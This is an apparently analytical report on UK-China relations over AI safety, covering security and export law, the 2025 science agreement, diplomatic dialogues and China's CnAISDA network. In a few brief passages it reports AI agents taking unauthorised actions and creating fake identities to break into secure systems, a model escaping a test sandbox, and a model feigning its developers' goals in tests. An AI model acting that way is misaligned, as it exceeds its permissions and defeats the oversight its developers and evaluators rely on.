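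The Act also created the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which opened on 1 July 2025 and has two tiers. Under the first, anyone directed by any foreign state to influence British politics must register. The second, the enhanced tier, covers almost any activity in the UK that certain governments direct. When the scheme opened, the enhanced tier applied to Russia and Iran but not to China.

Under the first tier, a British scientist can run an experiment with a Chinese state laboratory without registering, but has to register if the laboratory directs them to lobby a minister about AI rules. If China were in the enhanced tier, the scientist might also have to register the experiment if a Chinese government body directed it. The work would still be allowed, but the requirement would probably make some universities hesitate.

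Dunning estimated that at least 1,000 members of the Chinese Communist Party work for British universities, and said the party binds them to secrecy and discipline. He wanted universities to record membership as a possible conflict of interest, as they would a financial stake, rather than dismiss these staff. He thought universities' own registers might suit this better than the foreign influence scheme.

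### How the rules apply to shared tests

The table applies these rules to the three levels of cooperation at which the two sides exchange technical knowledge.

| Rule | Status | Level 2: publishable findings | Level 3: joint research | Level 4: unpublished tests or model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University checks and RCAT | Advice | A brief check on the partner | A full check | A full check, though a government body would also need advice from elsewhere |
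| Foreign Office vetting | Binding | Rarely matters | Applies if a Chinese researcher joins a British laboratory | Applies if a Chinese researcher joins a British laboratory |
| Export controls | Binding | Published information is exempt | Basic research is exempt, but private software may not be | A licence for listed technology, and sometimes for other items |
| National Security and Investment Act | Binding | Rarely matters | Could matter if the partner gains rights to an invention | Could matter if the partner gains rights to the material |
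| National Security Act | Binding | Published material is safe | Open work is safe | Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime |
| Foreign influence register | Binding | Depends on who directs the work and why | Depends on who directs the work and why | Depends on who directs the work and why |

Level 2 is legally simple. UK AISI and a CnAISDA member would not need a licence under British rules to compare guidance that each had already published. As in the United States, the conversation around the documents is riskier than the documents themselves.

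At level 3, a British university and the Shanghai AI Lab could study whether models can detect that they are being evaluated. The university would check the laboratory for military links and perhaps ask RCAT about it. If the partners planned to publish everything, export controls would probably not apply to the results. But a Chinese doctoral student coming to Britain for the project would need clearance, and a six-month delay could make the research out of date because the models would have changed.

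At level 4, the difficulty of an exchange depends on its content, much as it does under American rules. Sharing refusal rates probably requires no licence, but sharing an answer key about pathogens might. British permission wouldn't always be enough, because UK AISI would also have to comply with US export law and its agreements with the developers who gave it access.

### The November 2025 science agreement

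Lord Vallance, the British science minister, and Chen Jiachang, China's vice-minister of science and technology, led a meeting of the UK-China Joint Commission in Beijing on 11 November 2025. The two governments use the commission to review their scientific cooperation. It hadn't met since 2021, when it met online, and hadn't met in person since 2018, according to PoliticsHome's *UK And China Set To Hold Talks On Science In Beijing*.

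The two sides agreed to focus joint research on parts of four fields, as set out in the UK government's *Joint statement from the 11th UK and China Joint Commission Meeting* (2025):

- climate change and environment
- planetary sciences and astronomy
- health
- agriculture and food research

Even within these fields, the governments won't support some topics, because of each country's security needs and laws. Vallance called the four fields "uncontroversial". Satellites, remote sensing and robotics all have obvious military uses. A 2017 agreement had also promised cooperation on them, but China Economic Review's *UK scales back China scientific collaboration* reports that the new one left them out.

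The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, so it doesn't prohibit AI research. Universities are independent of the government, which encourages them to work with foreign partners if they follow its security rules. The list of agreed fields mainly affects public money and official support. Christopher Smith of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, told MPs in June 2026 that he wanted to invest in those fields with confidence. An AI safety project with a Chinese partner would need another justification.

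UK AISI is part of the government, so it can't ignore the list as easily. Ministers could still approve a technical project with a Chinese institute, and Britain's AI dialogue with China is separate from the commission. But an official proposing the project would have to explain why the government should support joint work in a field it had just left off the list.

### Why AI is missing from the list

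The government hasn't given a specific reason for leaving AI out. When it announced the November meeting, it said it supports work in areas where Britain stands to benefit, "while recognising that other areas pose more risk". It also argued that refusing to engage with China at all would harm the national interest.

In March 2026, Vallance told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government had been "careful" about engaging with China in areas of mutual benefit (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He also discussed a framework that sorts technologies by whether Britain should "own" them, collaborate on them or get access to them. He said Britain couldn't own all of AI and would have to collaborate, but needed to know "which bits of that we must have in the UK". He didn't say whether China could be a collaborator.

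These remarks suggest that ministers treat AI mainly as a technology to build up and protect. Climate research can help both countries without giving either a military advantage, but advances in AI may be useful for almost anything. James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe had told the same committee in July 2025 that governments fear a rival could use better AI to speed up its other research. He stressed that this theory was unproven and warned that treating AI as an arms race could discourage countries from working together on its safety.

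If the government can exclude sensitive topics from health research, it could also have allowed work on a few safe topics in AI, such as a shared definition of an AI incident, without opening the whole field. The best argument against this is that safe topics are harder to separate from sensitive ones in AI, because safety research can also make models more capable. Officials already take months to decide about two doctoral students, and they might struggle to check every project.

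Smith said that if Parliament outlawed all scientific work with China, the ban would harm British science and be very difficult to enforce, since scientists everywhere read the same papers. But he thought British science could cope with a list of permitted and forbidden fields.

### UK AISI's own position

None of the laws described above singles out UK AISI. It has said in job advertisements that it may be able to hire people of any nationality, though recruits must pass a background check and it prefers those who could get counter-terrorism clearance. A Chinese citizen could apply, but might find it hard to get the clearance for sensitive work.

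The institute's place in government probably limits its dealings with China more than any single rule does. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, as is the investment security unit, which examines deals under the 2021 Act. The people who would run a joint test now work closely with officials who see China mainly as a security problem.

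### Where the system leaks

Britain's rules work best for formal partnerships. When a university signs a contract and money changes hands, the project goes through checks and often to RCAT. Dunning said that the worst past arrangements, such as multimillion-pound programmes at Manchester or Imperial with the Chinese military, no longer happen.

Informal work is much harder to control. Dunning told MPs he had a list of recent papers on subjects such as coordinating swarms of drones, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. A researcher who writes a paper with an old friend in China may never tell the university. Smith agreed that universities find it hardest to know who is talking to whom when an idea is new.

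Universities can also be unaware of informal contact in AI safety, where researchers often start by discussing a published model with Chinese colleagues. Most of these conversations are harmless, but a university that doesn't know about them can't warn a researcher that a colleague's laboratory also works for the military.

Universities have responded with compulsory training. Moore said some successful academics ask for real examples of research cooperation going wrong, but universities can offer only anonymised or hypothetical American cases because the British government hasn't released its own. MI5 warned universities about threats to AI and other sensitive research in April 2024, but Hüsch thought researchers needed more frequent and specific warnings. She also pointed out that academics have to judge security risks without the information intelligence agencies hold, while publishing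 helps their careers.

The checks also cost money. In a March 2026 commentary, RUSI argued that universities bear too much of the burden and that their guidance is ambiguous. Moore proposed a government fund of about £100 million over three or four years, modelled on one in Canada, where some universities now employ Mandarin-speaking experts who can trace a partner's owners. Smith was less convinced, saying that Canada has a different university system and that extra regulation could slow decisions further.

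Better-funded checks could help safety research as well as restrict it. A university that can quickly establish that a Chinese laboratory has no military ties can approve a project with it. Without a quick answer, the university is more likely to refuse the project or wait for officials, who already have too few experts.

### Spying cases and the new embassy

A series of disputes has made any cooperation with China politically risky in Britain. In 2025 prosecutors dropped a case against two men who were accused of spying for China in Westminster and denied it. According to Great Yorkshire Radio, prosecutors said the government wouldn't provide evidence that China had been a threat to national security between 2021 and 2023, when the offences allegedly took place. The prime minister said Britain hadn't classed China as an "enemy" at the time, though the National Cyber Security Centre had described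 it as a serious cyber threat in those years.

The collapse of the case left both supporters and opponents of engagement unsatisfied. The allegations never went to a full trial, so the public doesn't know how strong they were. The government also looked reluctant to call China a threat, and ministers who support cooperation now have to show that they aren't naive. Vallance flew to Beijing for the science talks only weeks later, and Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets ‘mutually beneficial’ research with China trip* reported his visit alongside the spying claims and alleged Chinese interference on British campuses.

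China's plan for a large new embassy near the Tower of London caused a similar argument, because opponents feared it could become a base for spying. The government approved the plan in January 2026, which shows that ministers will sometimes accept a security risk for the sake of the relationship. The decision doesn't directly affect AI research, but it gave critics another reason to watch for concessions to Beijing.

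In spring 2026 a court convicted people under the National Security Act of assisting the Hong Kong authorities. The Foreign Office summoned the Chinese ambassador on 8 May and told him that Britain wouldn't tolerate foreign states harassing people in the UK, according to the FCDO's *Statement* (2026). Although the case didn't involve scientific research, it showed that prosecutors can win cases linked to China under the Act, which replaced the espionage law used in the Westminster case.

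### The dispute over AI-enabled hacking

The most important dispute for UK AISI is over cyberattacks. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure, such as energy or transport, within two years. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI for such operations, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He said AI would let attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale, though it hadn't created new kinds of attack.

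Horne's statement is an intelligence assessment of what China could do and probably wants to do. He didn't claim that China has already carried out an AI-powered attack on British infrastructure, and outsiders can't check the secret evidence behind his assessment. Britain has accused China of ordinary hacking for years, and in December 2025 it sanctioned two China-based companies over alleged cyberattacks.

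On 4 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that Britain was using old accusations about cyberattacks to suppress China's AI development. She warned that this would damage mutual trust and Britain's "credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She also said that AI-related cyber risks threaten every country and called for new international rules under the United Nations.

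In Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy used UK AISI's own research to criticise Britain. The institute had found that agents running on American models took unauthorised actions during its tests, and that one created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Xiao argued that Western institutions discovered these capabilities first and then accused China of wanting to use them. The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations.

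Xiao's argument doesn't rebut the NCSC's claim, because a test that exposes dangerous behaviour in an American model is no evidence of China's intentions. UK AISI also helps defenders everywhere by publishing the result. But the report about Mythos gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that Western governments want the same offensive tools they warn about. Chinese officials may also wonder whether an institute that works with GCHQ's cyber experts would use a joint test to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems.

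Cyber evaluations are therefore probably the hardest subject for UK AISI to discuss with a Chinese partner, even though they are among the tests it does best. Each side could suspect the other of collecting attack methods. Loss of control would be easier to justify discussing, because a shared test for it doesn't have to include a method for breaking into networks.

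## How has the UK government dealt with China on AI safety?

The British government has talked to China about AI safety since 2023, when it invited a Chinese delegation to the first AI safety summit. The two governments held a formal dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025. Publicly known contact has been limited to meetings and joint statements, and UK AISI has announced no project with a Chinese institute. Britain's most ambitious plan, a global agreement on AI safety during its 2027 presidency of the G20, still needs China's support.

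### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak invited China to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 despite strong opposition, including from his own party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, argued that Beijing sees AI as a tool for state control and national security. Sunak replied that nobody could have a substantive conversation about AI without the leading AI nations, and that "China is indisputably one of those", according to the South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation*.

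Truss was right that the two governments want different things from AI. But the summit was about dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, which could spread from any country that builds powerful models, whatever its government wants. Inviting China to the summit also put few secrets at risk, because its main product was a public declaration.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation and spoke on the first day. He offered more dialogue on AI safety and Chinese help in building an international framework. He also said all countries, regardless of size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. This echoed China's plan for governing AI from the month before, which opposed "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries.

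China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm and called for a global response, but the declaration did not oblige them to do anything. According to the South China Morning Post, it was the first international agreement that both China and the United States had signed since 2018.

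On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which didn't include China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release. So from the start Britain discussed the risks with China but kept the testing, UK AISI's main purpose, to this smaller group.

### Singer's case for narrow engagement

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to review Britain's whole relationship with China. That October, as foreign secretary David Lammy left for Beijing, Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) that AI safety was one of the few subjects on which the two countries could usefully work together. Singer started from interests that the two governments share. Neither wants a terrorist to make a biological weapon with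 a chatbot's help, or an AI system that lies to its developers to run a power grid. Both dangers had become less hypothetical, as OpenAI had just reported that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and had sometimes pretended in tests to share its developers' goals.

Singer also thought Beijing was ready to listen. Premier Li Qiang and foreign minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of human control, and at a major meeting in 2024 the Communist Party had linked AI safety to national security. Britain, which had founded the first AI safety institute and hosted the first summit, could act as an intermediary between Beijing and Washington.

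He took three proposals from a joint statement by leading Chinese and Western scientists:

- agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, including a way to bring together the countries' safety authorities
- a framework to stop the development of models that reach certain levels of risk
- public funding for independent research on safety and on ways to verify developers' safety tests

Singer wanted to limit Britain's work with China. He ruled out common ground on content, because Chinese law requires AI-generated text to reflect "core socialist values". He also wanted officials to check every technical exchange in case it improved China's AI, and said Britain already had the experts to do this. UK AISI's staff could probably judge an exchange about testing. But other officials have been slow to decide even on Chinese doctoral students, so the rest of the government may be less prepared than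 he assumed.

Speeches and party documents show that Chinese leaders want to be seen taking AI risks seriously, but they do not show how much those leaders would give up to reduce them.

Two years later, Britain has announced no agreement with China on any of the three proposals. The closest thing to the first proposal is the incident channel that China agreed to set up with the United States in September 2026. Those two countries now talk directly, so Britain is less useful as a go-between than it was in 2024.

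### The Beijing dialogue of May 2025

UK and Chinese officials stayed in contact between the summit and the first formal talks, but little is known about that contact. In *China*, a written answer to Parliament, Foreign Office minister West (2025) said that officials had maintained "regular contact" with Chinese counterparts on AI safety since Bletchley, but she didn't say what they discussed.

The British and Chinese governments met in Beijing on 20 May 2025 for their first dialogue devoted to AI. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones, a technology director at the British Foreign Office. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the participants. China sent officials from its economic planning commission, its science and industry ministries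 and its internet regulator. Britain sent officials from its science and business departments, the Cabinet Office and its embassy in Beijing.

The list includes neither UK AISI nor a Chinese testing institute. UK AISI was part of the science department at the time, so one of its staff could have attended as a department official, but nobody has said that this happened. Without testers, the two sides would have struggled to compare their tests, though they could still have compared their policies.

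According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the two sides discussed the opportunities and challenges of AI and each other's policies. They supported "mutual learning, and practical cooperation", agreed to keep in touch about global rules, and promised to help developing countries build their AI capacity. They also backed the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. The ministry mentions safety only as part of the "sound, safe, and orderly development" of AI, and names no specific danger.

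Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, noted soon afterwards in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that Britain had released no account of its own, and none seems to have appeared since. Concordia thought the British might have raised frontier risks, given their usual interests, but couldn't confirm it. The lack of a British account matters because China's puts Chinese priorities first, namely UN programmes and poorer countries. Outsiders could compare the two sides' accounts of the Geneva talks of 2024, because Washington published what it had said about misuse of AI, but they had only China's account of the Beijing talks.

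Unlike the Americans in Geneva, the British had a counterpart who specialised in the subject. Sun later became the Chinese foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, so a British official who met him in 2025 now knows the person in charge. The ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) shows him speaking for China at the press conference for its main AI conference in July 2026.

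Days before the dialogue, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, called for international cooperation on AI and for tests and assessments of its risks. But he also complained that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far, in ways that could harm joint work on science and technology.

In June 2025 Lammy told MPs the result of the government's China review. He said Britain needed new dialogues with China on climate, development, global health, science and trade, according to the Commons record on Westminster Brief. He also admitted that few British officials spoke Mandarin, and announced a China training scheme for diplomats. He did not list AI among the subjects for dialogue, and the science agreement that followed in November did not include it either.

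### Was there a second round in 2026?

The UK and China have probably not held a second AI dialogue since their 2025 meeting. The only evidence for one is an entry by a regulatory news service, MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), which describes a dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026. The entry matches the 2025 meeting almost exactly, with the same day and month, the same two chairs, the same departments on both sides and the same main topics. If the 2026 date is right, the dialogue has become annual.

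MLex calls Jones "director of Technology & Analysis", a title Sun (2025) had already given him the year before in *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development*, a report for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The Chinese ministry had called him director of an international science and technology department. The British foreign secretary visited Beijing less than two weeks after the supposed second round, and neither government's account of her visit mentioned that round.

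Some evidence does point to a second round. MLex says the meeting took place on a Wednesday, and the date fell on a Wednesday in 2026 but not in 2025, although an editor working from a wrong date would have written the same. Governments also often send the same people to a regular meeting. Still, neither government is known to have confirmed a second round, so the record supports only one.

### A forum on cyberattacks

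In January 2026 Britain and China set up a forum where their security officials can discuss cyberattacks. According to Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026), it followed a series of hacking accusations that had soured relations. The forum is meant to improve communication, let officials talk privately about how each side deters attacks, and keep disputes from escalating. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources because the two governments hadn't made the agreement public.

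The forum, called the Cyber Dialogue, isn't known to cover AI specifically, but AI is changing the attacks it deals with. If a British company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, officials who already knew each other through the forum could explain that it wasn't a state attack. Britain had the forum eight months before the US and China agreed on their incident channel.

Nobody has said publicly whether the forum has ever met or been used to pass on a warning. If it has met, it didn't prevent the public quarrel of November 2026 over AI-powered hacking. Private talks might still have made that quarrel less dangerous, for example by letting the British explain beforehand what they planned to say.

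### Two ministerial visits

Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited China later in January 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "long-term and consistent comprehensive strategic partnership", a phrase that both foreign ministers repeated in June, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026). No result on AI safety from the visit is publicly known. The visit mattered for AI mainly because it made further meetings easier.

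Foreign secretary Yvette Cooper visited Beijing and Shenzhen in June 2026. The British side of the comparison below comes from the UK government's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India*.

| | British account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, talks with Wang Yi | Iran, Ukraine, Sudan, Ebola and economic stability; no mention of AI | Cooper offers deeper cooperation on AI, trade, finance, energy and climate; no mention of AI safety |
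| Shenzhen, meetings with technology companies | Cooper calls for international standards and cooperation on AI safety and security | Not covered |

Each government publicised the part of the visit that suited it. Beijing presented AI as a field of cooperation like trade or energy, while London told the British public about AI safety. Wang also asked Britain to "define security boundaries in a reasonable way", which probably meant fewer restrictions on Chinese companies. If the British account is complete, Cooper made the case for AI safety to businesses but not to the minister who could act on it. Such accounts leave a lot out, though, so she may have raised it in both cities.

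The Shenzhen part was close to Track 1.5. One participant, Shaoshan Liu, who heads research on AI for robots at a Shenzhen institute, wrote afterwards in the South China Morning Post that AI was "no longer only a technological race". Liu's *China-UK cooperation vital in ensuring the AI era puts people first* argued that the two countries could combine their strengths to make AI safe and inclusive. Neither government announced any follow-up.

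### Burnham's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and soon made AI one of his main international subjects. On his way to the UN General Assembly in September, he told reporters that Britain was "uniquely placed" to lead on AI because it had close ties with the United States, improving ties with the EU, and "decent relations" with China and India, according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting*.

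His speech the next day showed how different those relationships are. *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026) called Britain an "honest broker" that could bring a divided world together. Burnham said that Britain works with China, but not on what. He was more specific about the US: he called Britain its closest ally, announced a new AI defence partnership with Washington, and said that UK AISI was working "hand in glove" with the US and the leading laboratories. Officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt that Britain is neutral, and they had another reason to in November, when Britain signed the American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

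Burnham gave MPs more detail on 30 November. He wants the G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, countries would agree to:

- keep humans in control of AI systems and able to step in when something goes wrong
- make developers disclose risks and report incidents
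- let independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks
- make sure that AI benefits the public

EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) instead lists protection against misuse as the fourth point, and stresses that other governments haven't agreed to any of this yet.

China is a member of the G20, so the plan gives Britain its best reason since Bletchley to negotiate with Beijing about AI safety. The first point should be easy to agree on in words. In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. It will be harder to agree to let independent experts assess companies. China might refuse to let foreigners examine its developers, and the Trump administration prefers voluntary testing and opposes global regulation.

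Burnham compares his plan with the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles and each applied them at home in its own way. This approach might suit both powers better than an international regulator. It would also let each government judge whether it was keeping its own promises, so the compact could end up as vague as the Bletchley Declaration.

The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report of December 2026, says Burnham would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions suggested something like a "coalition of the willing". That would be faster, but if China stayed out, Britain would again face the problem Sunak described in 2023, an agreement without one of the leading AI nations. According to the same report, Burnham will probably begin with private talks and avoid any big public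 step when he takes over the presidency in Miami in mid-December.

UK AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the Miami meeting. If a Chinese testing institute sent comments, the two sides could discuss them without revealing secrets. This would be the first publicly known exchange of technical findings between UK AISI and a Chinese counterpart.

### How far contact has gone

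| Step | What is known to have passed between the two sides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Views and a public declaration | 1 |
| Foreign Office contacts since Bletchley | Views; the details aren't public | 1 |
| AI dialogue, May 2025 | Views on policy and a promise of "mutual learning" | 1 |
| Cyber Dialogue, January 2026 | An agreement to talk | 1, or 4 if either side uses it to pass on incident reports |
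| Starmer's visit, January 2026 | Nothing known on AI safety | None known |
| Cooper's visit, June 2026 | A British appeal for common standards | 1 |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | No known talks with China yet | None yet; comments on the draft standards would be 2 |

Britain does far more with its allies than with China. In January 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about AI governance during a debate on economic talks with China. Treasury minister Spencer Livermore replied in the *FST letter on AI governance*, citing UK AISI's "strong bilateral links" with other countries' institutes and its agreement with the US institute. He named no link with China. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking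 countries, and hold regular exchanges on testing methods. They will also explore swapping staff and coordinating evaluations. Much of this cooperation is at levels 3 and 4.

UK AISI can still test Chinese open-weight models without a Chinese partner. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the institute's test sandbox in August 2026. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Ministers were already monitoring Chinese open models. In the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, technology minister Narayan (2025) said that openness helps innovation but may let malicious actors remove a model's safeguards.

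Kimi K3's escape would be a good subject for a first technical conversation. Both governments worry about losing control of AI, and China's testers could run the same model. The institute would only have to withhold details of any unfixed weaknesses in its sandbox. There is no public sign that the institute has discussed the result with Moonshot or Chinese officials.

### Has engagement produced anything besides statements?

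A sceptic could say that three years of contact have produced a declaration, one confirmed dialogue and a few remarks by ministers. That record looks worse when compared with energy. In the same answer that reported regular contact on AI, West said Britain's energy secretary was going to Beijing to sign a clean energy partnership, hold the eighth round of an energy dialogue and invite Chinese officials to sign a climate memorandum. So the two governments can sign agreements and meet regularly when they want to. They haven't done so on AI, probably because both see it as a source of military and economic power.

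Ministers reply that refusing to talk would be worse. During her June trip, Cooper rejected "cancel culture" in foreign policy and said that Britain "has to engage with the biggest powers", including those it disagrees with. She had earlier told MPs that Britain needed both stronger security against China and engagement with it on trade and climate, according to Westminster Brief. In response, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson cited the security minister's warning about Chinese efforts to infiltrate Parliament and raised Beijing's plans for a large embassy in London. Because of such general objections to China, any minister who proposed technical work on AI would need a strong case, but the objections don't show that talking about AI safety is itself dangerous.

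The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that engagement with China works. According to Singer, Chinese leaders have repeatedly praised the summit, and concern about catastrophic risks grew among Chinese AI experts afterward. Britain's invitation to China may have helped, but AI models also became much more powerful in those years, and Chinese scientists had their own reasons to worry. It would be hard to show that the invitation changed what China did.

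Some of the benefits may also be invisible. If regular contact means that a British official knows whom to call in an emergency, that benefit will only show when an emergency happens. But secrecy makes it impossible to check whether such benefits exist, and the British government made this worse by publishing no account of the Beijing dialogue. It could at least have listed the risks its officials raised.

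The talks don't seem to have made Britain softer on China. Its cyber agency criticised Beijing by name in November 2026, after the dialogue, the cyber forum and both visits. So the talks have done little harm, but they have been too general to show whether China would do more. A second AI dialogue could show this if Britain brought UK AISI's testers and put the institute's draft standards on the agenda. China would then have to decide whether to send testers of its own.

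## What limits cooperation on the Chinese side?

A Western institute that wants to compare safety tests with China has no single agency to contact there, since the researchers who test models have little authority and most of the officials in charge lack the expertise. Beijing also objects to the terms on which Western governments offer cooperation, and Chinese law restricts what researchers may share. But Chinese regulators are writing domestic rules on AI systems that escape human control, so these obstacles can't all come from indifference to the danger.

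### A network without testers of its own

CnAISDA is a coalition whose main job is to represent China abroad, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In June 2025 it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own. Its website was only in English, and its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua University in Beijing. UK AISI, by comparison, had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year.

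Several of CnAISDA's members do test models. The table combines the membership given in Asia Society's 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, with the topics that *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended before CnAISDA existed.

| Member | Recommended topic | Likely difficulty for a Western partner |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank | Evaluations | Many of its tests concern forbidden content |
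| Shanghai AI Lab | Research and evaluations | It exists mainly to support China's AI industry |
| Institute for AI International Governance, at Tsinghua | International cooperation | It studies policy and doesn't specialise in testing |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | International cooperation | It is on the US Entity List |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), also under the industry ministry | None | It provides services to the military industry |

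The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted CnAISDA's launch, is also a member. TC260, the standards committee that the survey recommended for work on safety standards, isn't among the members Asia Society names.

If UK AISI asked CnAISDA how often Chinese models refuse dangerous biology questions, the network would have to pass the question to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab. It isn't clear that the network could make either of them answer, because its members are independent. Approaching one member directly might be quicker, but that member couldn't speak for China.

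CCID's membership is awkward for Western security officials. Singer and colleagues found that CCID had little connection with AI and that it helps turn the products of "military-civilian innovation" into usable goods. They suggest it may be a member to provide administrative support, or to represent industry's interests among the safety specialists. A British university that checked the whole network for military links would find one, even if it only wanted to work with Tsinghua.

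CnAISDA's link to the state is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the network in Paris, says it was set up with government support, but nobody has said publicly which department provided it. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

### From a conference panel to Paris

The idea of a Chinese institute came from scientists and policy experts who already knew their Western counterparts. In June 2024, at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes, and some claimed on their websites to represent China's official institute.

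Forming a network let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. Meinhardt and Webster point out in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* that the network also gave China a representative among the safety institutes, which had started their international network without the country. The name also suits two audiences, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

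At its launch in February 2025, CnAISDA presented an initiative in which the UN would be the main forum for governing AI and safety institutes would discuss common risks and share best practices. It also called for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. Stopping their spread is hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Fu Ying acknowledged that open models are easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems.

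CnAISDA has since continued mainly to convene discussions. On 18 July 2026, during China's main AI conference in Shanghai, it organised a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, which covered evaluation, standards and cooperation (Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026)). Those are the right subjects for an exchange with UK AISI or CAISI, but Asia Society found that the network still did no testing of its own in mid-2026, almost a year and a half after its launch.

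### Who decides in Beijing?

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China in most international talks on AI, but it can't give orders to the bodies that govern AI at home. It lacks the rank and budget to do so, according to Asia Society, and relies on outside experts, many of them at Tsinghua, for technical advice. Vice-premier He Lifeng, who leads the AI talks with Scott Bessent, is much more senior, but he is responsible for finance and trade, while another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees technology.

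The main domestic regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Developers must file many public AI services with it and pass a security assessment. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why political content features so heavily in Chinese assessments. The CAC sits under a party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post, so its warnings about AI can probably reach Xi quickly.

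Suppose CAISI used the new dialogue to propose that the two countries compare their tests of whether AI agents can break out of a closed environment. He's team could accept in principle. The testers would probably come from CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry, or from the Shanghai AI Lab. The CAC would want a say because it regulates AI services, and so would the Ministry of State Security because the tests involve hacking. The armed forces might object too. None of these bodies both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority over the others.

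Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and also finds one in Washington, where CAISI knows the models but can't control their release. The gap seems wider in China, because its testers don't appear to work as closely with domestic developers as CAISI's do. Asia Society also notes that US officials, including CAISI's, haven't engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists, so Beijing has had little reason to choose a counterpart.

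In a briefing written before the September summit, Asia Society hoped that a dialogue would push China to give a few CnAISDA members real testing authority. That would help more than another meeting of diplomats, but Beijing would have to favour some institutions over others, which it avoided by setting up CnAISDA as a network.

### Safety as containment

Chinese officials and state media suspect that American companies talk about safety to hold China back. They made this accusation most loudly in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the pace of frontier AI. China Daily, a state newspaper, described his support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War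 playbook", as Channel NewsAsia reports.

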